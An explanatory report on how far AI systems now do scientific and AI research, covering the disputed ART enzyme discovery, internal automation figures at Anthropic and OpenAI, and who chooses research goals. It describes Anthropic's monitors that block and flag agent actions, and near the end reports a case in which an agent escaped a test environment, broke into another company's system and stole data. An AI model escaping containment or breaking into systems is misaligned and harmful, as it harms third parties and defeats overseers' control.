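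About 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a row of short repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. Human scientists gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory experiments.

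ART exists in nature, so Claude didn't design this molecule. The agents contributed by choosing which leads to follow, a part of research design that people usually keep for themselves. How much they contributed is in dispute. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that the enzyme was already known from earlier studies. Anthropic claims that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system.

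The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports that the group had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years and hadn't yet published its results. Mestre asks whether Claude reached the finding by its own reasoning or with help from his group's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' inputs, and that its biologists had no access to such conversations.

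Both sides could be right. The Copenhagen group may have found ART first, and Claude may have found it again independently in public DNA data. In that case, the agents did in 21 hours something that skilled biologists had also managed. If the group's findings did reach the model, the search would be much weaker evidence of independent judgement. Only Anthropic has the training data and records that could settle the question, so for now outsiders can't verify either its account or Mestre's suspicion.

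Scientists also don't know what ART does. Anthropic says its first experiments suggest the system may be programmable, as CRISPR is, but other scientists haven't yet reviewed the results. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and said they deserve further study. To make a gene editor from ART, people would have to work out what it does, decide what they want it to cut or copy, and test altered versions in living cells.

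### Where automated design works best

The strongest results come from jobs with a complete specification. AMD's circuits and Bun's old code each defined almost everything the replacement should do. The requirements for OpenAI's small processor cores had gaps, and the models were free to leave out anything not mentioned in them. Jalapeño as a whole had no complete specification at the start. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI's engineers said at a conference that the specification took shape during the work. The measured gains from AI were largest in arithmetic circuits, where the required answer is always known.

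A test that is easy to run also matters, provided that designs which pass it really do work. Bun's tests came close to meeting that condition, and the 19 regressions are a rough measure of how far they fell short. Google's placement score is easy to compute, but the dispute over the method is partly about whether a good score leads to a good chip. ART has no easy test, because each guess about its function needs a laboratory experiment.

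It also helps if one part of a design can be changed without disturbing the others. Suppose a design has ten parts, with five possible versions of each. If the parts don't affect one another, 50 tests are enough to find the best version of every part. If they all interact, there are 5^10 combinations, or nearly 10 million. A chip designer can replace one multiplier without changing the rest of the chip, but moving one macro changes the wiring around many others. In Bun, dozens of agents could translate separate files at the same time, but Sumner's most troublesome errors came from pieces of code that depended on each other to compile.

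These conditions fit the published cases, but companies choose which cases to publish, and four fields are too few to show which condition matters most. The conditions also often occur together, because people who can say exactly what they want can usually write a test for it.

Some of the work of building AI meets all of these conditions. A kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip, has a known correct output and a running time that a computer can measure. For selected parts of one language model, AI-written kernels for Jalapeño ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. A more capable language model is much harder to specify. Nobody can list everything it should be able to do, tests on a small version may be misleading, and one change to the training data can alter many abilities at once.

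## How much of the work AI does inside AI laboratories

Writing a kernel is one of more than sixty kinds of task that Epoch AI lists as work done at a frontier AI company. Measuring how much of this work AI does requires information from inside the companies, and so far the companies have done most of the measuring themselves. Anthropic rated a large sample of its own tasks, and OpenAI counted how often its agents finished what researchers asked them to do. Both also published figures on code, spending and running time, which are easier to collect but harder to interpret.

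### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes three measurements: how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic built a prototype of the first measurement, called the R&D Automation Index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and sorted them into 542 groups, and Claude rated them on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. According to Mint, the records included company Slack messages.

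The share of work at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, where AI does large chunks of a task under close direction.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much Claude improved, because the scale has sharp boundaries. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to repair a crashed training run. If she had to correct it four times in February but only once in August, the task would move from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks were just below that boundary in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all to AL4 by August.

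Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be poor judges of work that AI produced. Work records are also incomplete. A message that reads "Claude fixed the crash" doesn't mention the hour an engineer spent steering it, so a rater would score the task too high. An agent that does a routine job may leave no message at all, which would make the index too low. If these errors stayed about the same from February to August, the rise is more reliable than the 26% figure.

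Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so supervision at AL4 can't mean watching each one closely. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent takes it. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Another system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so whoever ordered the work still has to judge its quality.

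### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To measure success, OpenAI used an AI classifier to review records of agents' work, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

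The September figures count a task as a success even if a person helped the agent. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In its November report, *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI found that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

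An agent working alone still fails at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a day. The "research intern" can sometimes do several days' work when someone directs it, but nobody could rely on it to finish a week's work alone.

The success rate also depends on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for three broad categories, and the technology site iXBT adds two narrower ones in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The table combines them with the three in OpenAI's own summary, so some rows may overlap.

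| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs the finished model for its users. The figure is low even though OpenAI's models wrote kernels for Jalapeño that beat those of human experts. A search can test each kernel separately and discard a hundred bad versions, whereas a change to a serving system has to fit in with a lot of other code, and the agent gets credit only if it finishes without help. Monitoring training runs may be easier than it sounds, because on most nights nothing goes wrong and the correct report is that all is well.

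All these rates depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. At the rates in the table, agents would succeed at 52% of an equal mix of monitoring and inference-coding jobs. If researchers learned what agents are good at and made four fifths of the jobs monitoring, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the model. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the gain. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, in which case the success rate would understate the improvement.

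The task lengths are uncertain too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the time bands are based on estimates of human effort, not on timing people doing the same work. If the classifier often mistakes one-hour tasks for three-hour ones, the success rate for three-hour tasks will look too high.

Even so, these figures come from real work, and they show much weaker performance than the usual tests do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below a given level. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on METR test tasks of about four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam applied the same 80% standard to the companies' internal data. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising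 OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible or unclear requests and faulty tools.

Naam estimates a 33-fold gap between the length of tasks that benchmark trends predict current models can do and the length they manage in OpenAI's real work. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows a particular system well may be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of about three. Benchmark tasks also have to be ones a computer can mark, and these tend to be tidier than the ones researchers face.

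### Why code, tokens and running time overstate progress

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers 80% a cautious figure because its records miss some of Claude's code and the rest includes code that other programs generated automatically. Its leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

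A share this high is possible even if people still write as much code by hand as they used to. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day and now merges 800 could still be writing 100 by hand, with Claude writing the other 700, or 87.5% of the total.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. For example, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because the company probably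 would not have assigned anyone to them for that long.

Running time is an even less direct measure of results, because an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in that time. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this counts all the hours that agents run, including parallel agents and the subagents they start. The total is 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, about the same as one agent running day and night.

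By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, according to Infobae, which was eleven times as many as in May. That is nearly two agents running around the clock. The August figure is per working day. For someone who works five days a week, October's 5.7 is about 8 per working day, so growth since August was faster than the two figures suggest.

At OpenAI, measures of work that are closer to a research result have risen less. The number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, has grown fastest. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that agent output for OpenAI's typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and the September report. Over a longer period, the amount of code each contributor shipped rose only several-fold. The number of experiments per active experimenter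 reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

Spending figures have the same problem. The median researcher used about $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, while the figure for the heaviest tenth of users rose from at least $7,000 to at least $23,000. OpenAI calculates these amounts at the prices it charges customers, so they are not what the company paid. They show that researchers find agents worth running when they don't have to pay for them.

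Token counts can also understate the most important work. OpenAI had its agents' output sorted into Epoch AI's six phases. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. A decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence, while the project's code might run to thousands of lines, so the token counts alone are weak evidence that people do the planning. OpenAI's interviews provide more direct evidence, since researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas in recent models.

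Counting finished tasks avoids some of these problems but is a poor measure of how much sooner a project ends. In a project that takes 100 hours, 80 might go to writing code and 20 to choosing the experiment and checking the result. If an agent cuts the coding to one hour, the coding is 80 times as fast, but the project still takes 21 hours, which is nearly five times as fast. People spend 20 of those hours on the work that the agent didn't speed up. If the agent also produces more code than a person would have, checking may take longer than before. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code increased.

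A decline in requests for help from colleagues at OpenAI is more convincing evidence of AI's role than most of the increases. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions, so researchers are probably taking them to AI instead.

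### What researchers think agents are worth

Another approach is to ask the people who use the agents. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

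OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The survey covered 101 people, according to iXBT.

The headcount answer allows a rough comparison with Anthropic's poll. If a team of ten would give up four people to keep its agents, then six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without. Assuming output is proportional to the number of people, each person produces 10/6, or about 1.7, times as much with agents as without. A team that could choose would let its least productive members go first, which would make the multiple even smaller.

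The questions were different, so the gap between 4 and 1.7 doesn't show that Claude is more useful than OpenAI's agents. People may also answer more carefully when they have to imagine losing four colleagues. Infobae reports that in another OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The question didn't measure how much better the newest model is, and a researcher can run many copies of a model but would have only one engineer.

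TechRadar reports researchers' complaints that agents still struggle with research judgement, software quality and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. Such mistakes can also inflate success rates. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent had clearly done the task without needing correction. A session with a mistake that nobody noticed until a week later could easily count as a success.

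### What laboratories don't report

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues looked for evidence of how far AI is speeding up its own development. They found that no company, from the frontier laboratories to the leading hardware makers, systematically reports what share of research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI produced.

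RAND published this in October 2026, after Anthropic's index and OpenAI's first report. Those two publications partly address the first item, but they use different methods, so their figures can't be compared. Anthropic's 26% is a share of its work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on work that researchers had already decided to delegate. A laboratory could have a high success rate and a low share if its researchers gave agents only easy tasks.

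The third item is the hardest to measure. A researcher may discuss an idea with an agent, change it after an experiment that another agent ran, and then combine it with three other people's ideas in one training run. To measure how much the agents' suggestions contributed, the company would have to train the model again without them, and nobody is likely to pay for a second frontier training run just to find out. Smaller experiments could test individual suggestions, and the company could at least record who proposed each change.

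Outsiders have seen a little of the internal evidence. Naam writes that METR recently examined Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude was speeding up AI progress, but that Anthropic made METR black out the most compelling evidence in its report. Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with data access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. With that access, they could sample the 15,000 tasks, ask the engineers who did them how much they had to step in, and compare the answers with Claude's ratings.

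## Who chooses the goals and the problems

The scale from AL0 to AL5 doesn't record where a request came from, so outside evaluators could confirm all of Anthropic's ratings without learning who thought the tasks were worth doing.

Agents set some of their own goals. If an engineer asks one to fix a crash, it may decide to read the logs first and then test one setting at a time, and each decision gives it a new subgoal. Few people mean subgoals like these when they ask whether AI can choose its own goals.

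### Three levels of goal

Suppose the head of a laboratory tells her staff to make the next model better at mathematics. She still has to decide what the improvement is for, such as helping twelve-year-olds with fractions or proving new theorems. These uses need different tests, because a good tutor has to work out why a child thinks 1/4 is bigger than 1/3, and a theorem prover doesn't. She also has to decide how much slower the model may become and whether it may get worse at anything else. These choices define the project's ultimate purpose and its standard of success.

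Suppose she chooses theorem proving as the goal and will judge the model by how many of its proofs a checking program accepts. Her researchers still need to choose a research problem. The model may fail because its training data contained few proofs, or because it doesn't detect its own mistakes. Each explanation suggests a different project, and the laboratory may have enough chips for only one.

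If they decide to work on mistakes, the project splits into sub-goals. Someone has to collect faulty proofs and decide whether the model should mark the wrong line or rewrite the whole proof. If the score drops halfway through training, finding out why becomes the immediate goal.

Whether something counts as a large goal or a step toward one depends on who is considering it. To the company's chief executive, making the model better at mathematics may be only a means of selling it to engineering firms. A small discovery can also change a large goal. Whoever investigates the drop in the score might find that the checking program accepts proofs with gaps, and then the head of the laboratory would need a new standard of success.

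### Lovelace, Turing, and Rittel and Webber

The argument that machines can't supply their own aims is older than the electronic computer. In 1843, the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow an analysis but not anticipate any new truth.

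Ada Lovelace suggested in her notes on the Analytical Engine that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work with. She thought people would have to supply the rules. The notes also contain a step-by-step plan for calculating a series of numbers on the engine, and a person specified every operation in it.

Alan Turing replied in his 1950 article "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", first to the claim that a machine can "never do anything really new". He answered that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught or follow from well-known general principles. He then considered the claim that a machine can never surprise us, and reported that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought the claim rested on a mistaken assumption, common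 among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

Later in the article, Turing proposed building a simple program and teaching it, roughly as one teaches a child. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine. His account describes today's language models better than Lovelace's does, since nobody writes their weights by hand.

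Turing's reply works well against the claim that machines can't find new methods. The engineer who asked Claude to trace the crashing training jobs didn't know which flag was at fault, so she couldn't have told Claude which one to look for. The reply is weaker on goals. AlphaEvolve can surprise a mathematician with a new way to pack circles, but the mathematician chose that problem.

In their 1973 article "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning", Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves, with "wicked" ones, such as reducing poverty. Planners can't describe a wicked problem without some idea of the solution. Someone who puts poverty down to a lack of skills is already thinking about training, while someone who blames a weak regional economy is thinking about investment.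 A chess player knows when she has found the checkmate, but planners stop work on a wicked problem because they run out of time, money or patience, and other people can only judge the result as better or worse.

If Rittel and Webber are right, a person often can't hand a designer a complete goal and leave, because she finds out what she wants by looking at attempts. OpenAI's engineers had this experience with Jalapeño, whose specification took shape during the work. Whoever produces the attempts therefore influences the goal. If an agent shows a laboratory head ten drafts of a mathematics tutor, she may come to want something she would not have asked for at the start, even though she makes every decision herself.

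### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested how well its models choose sub-goals. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended question, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

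Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

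A rough calculation combines the two results. Suppose that a fraction *d* of all decisions are detours, and that both percentages hold for the same model. The model's suggestion then wins a share of

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*).

If one decision in ten is a detour, the model wins about 24% of the time. It matches the researchers only if about 68% of their decisions are detours, and researchers who took that many would not get much done. The model could still be very useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, although she may not know at the time that she is on a detour.

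Hindsight probably distorts both percentages, because the judge knew how the researcher's step had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. This would favor the model when her step was a detour and the researcher when it was strong, so the true figures may be closer together than 64% and 20%. The rise from 51% to 64% is more reliable evidence because both models faced the same moments, but with only 129 of them, chance could shift either figure by eight or nine points.

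In all these sessions, someone had already decided what to investigate, so Anthropic's results don't show whether Claude would have recognised that the benchmark score was worth a week's work.

### Choosing research problems

Zitong Yang, who defended a dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford in March 2026 and later moved to OpenAI, thinks today's models can't choose their own problems. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports his argument that a system that truly taught itself would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks itself. At present, he says, people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. These two objections are connected, because a system that can't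 tell whether its last project worked has little basis for choosing the next one.

Agents break goals down when the whole job takes a few hours, so the dispute with Yang is about much larger goals. OpenAI interviewed its own researchers for its November 2026 report, and the interviews give some evidence about these larger goals. According to Infobae, the pre-training researchers said that people came up with every idea they named as central to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The models had helped to implement these ideas.

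For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

These are recollections, and people tend to remember their own part in a conversation best. The change between the two models is also only partly about choosing problems, because most central ideas in pre-training are methods, and a researcher who works one out with Codex has usually already decided that the problem matters. Some researchers said that agents lack "research taste", the field's term for judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to drop an approach. *ИИ-агенты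 OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* quotes a pre-training researcher who believed their own sense of which ideas deserve attention was better than the agents', but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

In a much larger experiment, agents chose specific hypotheses within broad themes set by people. It ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints (papers not yet reviewed by a journal). People at the 35 participating laboratories also chose the models and budgets, while the agents designed and ran the experiments and wrote 936 studies, most of them led by a single agent. The agents also exchanged about 9,500 messages, in which they criticised one another's plans and sometimes withdrew their own claims. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* lists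 subjects such as language-model post-training and the inner workings of neural networks, so much of this was research on AI.

The organisers compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints. Two AI judges scored them without being told which were by humans, and *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* reports the average scores out of ten.

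| Quality | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The gap in novelty looks small in these scores but much larger by another measure. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. The agents covered about as wide a range of topics as people did, but without human direction they concentrated on small open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

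Budgets may explain part of this. Experiments on small, free models are cheap, and a graduate student with the same budget might have made the same choice. The human authors could also have used AI to find their ideas. According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, nobody has fully verified the laboratories' own reports of how much their staff intervened.

The high scores for rigour need more caution than the low scores for novelty. Soha reports that serious criticisms were checked against the code and data in 156 cases, and that the check overturned the main conclusion in 77 of them. An AI judge that reads only the text can't detect such errors, and a careful style may be enough to earn a high score.

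If that rate of one in five held for all 936 studies, the agents produced about 187 that were new in twelve weeks, along with four times as many that were not. In AlphaEvolve's searches, a low success rate does little harm because a program discards the failures. The alphaXiv organisers had no such program, so although the agents had taken over much of the work of proposing research problems, people still had to go through the studies to decide which results deserved attention.

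*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a smaller trial with a similar result. In each of five runs, a coding agent chose its own question and produced a finished paper without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as good enough, or nearly so, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. The study also reports that the kind of research changed with the one or two sentences that set the area, so a person who writes only those sentences still makes part of the choice.

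Agents that start with an ambitious problem may not stay with it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two projects, and in both the agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day.

### Choosing the purpose

No comparable experiment exists for choosing the ultimate purpose, and it is hard to see how anyone would score one. A judge can look back at a research session and see which step would have saved time, but can't determine in the same way whether the laboratory should have built a tutor instead of a theorem prover, because that depends on whom the laboratory wants to help.

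People also leave much of what they want unstated. Schlak describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which an agent escaped from a protected test environment, reached the internet, broke into another AI company's system and stole data. OpenAI had set up the test, but the agent chose the break-in as a sub-goal. Whatever the written instructions were, the break-in conflicted with what the company wanted. As agents choose more of their own sub-goals, companies have to state or enforce more of what they want.

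*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that institutions for AI agents must be based on legitimate human authority over shared objectives, research priorities and acceptable risks. This is a claim about who has the right to decide, so evidence that a model makes excellent decisions would not refute it.

### Whether training can supply research taste

For research problems, the quality of the choice does matter, and the evidence so far can be read in two ways. One reading is that taste is a skill that models can learn like any other. Anthropic points out that models were once bad at explaining jokes and working out what another person believes, and later became good at both. It sees the rise from 51% to 64% as an early sign that the same is happening with research judgment. It also argues that AI usually advances when researchers make something larger, see what breaks and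 fix it, and rarely through sudden insights. Choosing the next problem in such work may not take much taste.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, is trying to build systems that look for their own problems. They run on what he calls open-ended algorithms, which learn from each problem and then look for a harder one, rather than waiting to be given another as ordinary programs do. Schlak reports that Clune's company, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised more than $650 million to create an AI that poses and solves its own research questions. Clune believes solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refinement, but the founders have said little about how they will proceed.

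On the other reading, current training doesn't produce this kind of judgment. Anthropic also allows that more compute and data might not give models whatever separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that this might take a new idea about how to build them.

One reason to take this seriously is that reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. An agent that looks for a bug gets its score within hours, and a company can produce millions of such attempts. But it may take months to learn whether a research problem was a good choice. A laboratory that receives a hundred proposals and pursues ten also never finds out what the other ninety would have produced. Published papers have the same gap, since they seldom record the questions that people dropped.

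This is a shortage of data, though, and it may not be permanent. Agents make it easier to try proposals that people would have rejected. The alphaXiv organisers have released their agents' manuscripts, code, reviews and messages, including failed experiments, and a developer could train a model on such records. Scores from small trials would help most with problems whose value shows up quickly, and less with ideas that only work on very large models.

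The evidence for the first reading is strongest for sub-goals, where there is a clear trend. For research problems, the evidence is a single snapshot from alphaXiv and a few researchers' memories of a change between two OpenAI models. A laboratory could learn more by asking each new model to rank proposals that the laboratory has tried but never published, then comparing the rankings with the actual results. If the rankings improved from one model to the next, that would be good evidence that training can supply taste.

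### Keeping people in the role by choice

Some researchers think people should keep choosing the problems even if AI learns to do it. Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, make this case in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They expect AI to surpass people on every measurable task in the long run, but they think developers should aim for "co-improvement", in which people and AI do research together, rather than for systems that improve themselves without people.

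Weston and Foerster's list of shared activities begins with identifying problems. People and AI would define goals together, look for the failures of current systems and propose unexplored directions. Later items include building benchmarks, designing experiments and analysing errors. Weston and Foerster want developers to train models to collaborate on research, and to test how well they do it, much as developers have trained models to code.

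They give two main reasons. The first is safety. People who take part in every round have more chances to steer, and a system told to "solve AI" on its own might pursue a version of the goal that ignores human needs. The second is speed. People and AI are currently good at different things, so together they should find the next major change of method sooner.

Unlike the argument from safety, the argument from speed depends on people having better taste. Once a model chose problems better than the researchers working with it, consulting them would slow it down, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to stop consulting them. Weston and Foerster don't compare the two approaches in an experiment or say who decides when the person and the AI disagree.

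*Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026), a paper on using agents in plasma physics, argues that people remain responsible for judging which conjecture deserves sustained computing power and what evidence would change the physics. The system should therefore be open enough for scientists to follow its decisions, and people should re-examine disputed results.

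Some scientists already partly share this choice with AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring directions, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. All of the scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so the sample probably leans towards keen users. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all have ties to OpenAI.

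A scientist who picks one of twenty suggestions from ChatGPT still makes the final decision, but she can't choose a question that neither she nor the model thought of. If most researchers in her field ask the same model, many of them will see similar lists. More suggestions also add pressure to choose quickly. Anthropic says its employees, working with its models, now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

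## Can AI systems invent new methods?

A researcher who has picked a good problem still needs a way to solve it. Often she can look up or adapt an existing method. Otherwise she has to invent one, and she may not know for weeks whether it works.

Novelty is a matter of degree. Suppose a laboratory wants its model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. An agent could change the learning rate, combine two published techniques that nobody has tried together, or think of a training signal that no paper describes. Any of these might reduce mistakes by the same amount.

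### AI-written papers under peer review

Early claims that AI systems could do original research relied on the judgment of human reviewers. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced its AI Scientist, which runs a project from idea to finished paper. Sakana submitted three papers by an improved version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, but Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Sakana's results appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). Zochi, a system from the company Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a conference on language processing, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

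Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a paper's acceptance by a conference is weak evidence. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each paper has a one in five chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance is 49% with three submissions and 89% with ten. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, but other developers don't have to do the same.

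Reviewers also usually read the text without running the code. Times Higher Education reports that AI reviewers that did this in the alphaXiv experiment missed flaws.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, looked for better-informed judges. They gave an agent the main research question of a good paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

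They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about chatbot personalities. Training a model to be more cheerful changes its weights, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a direction. Adding more or less of that direction might make the model more or less cheerful. The agent had to find out whether developers could measure, combine and control personality traits this way.

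The other paper was about TabPFN, a type of neural network that makes predictions from tables. A hospital could give it the records of past patients, with their outcomes, and have it predict the outcomes of new ones. If the new patients differ from the old, the predictions may get worse without anyone noticing, because the true outcomes are known only months later. The agent had to design an alarm for this problem that stayed silent for harmless changes, such as a switch of units, and exploited something particular to these networks.

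Each project used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. The agent had internet access, rented graphics chips, $3,000 of credit for its own use of Claude, and five days, which the researchers extended to six. It could start other agents to help it and send drafts to several AI reviewers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no advice on the research.

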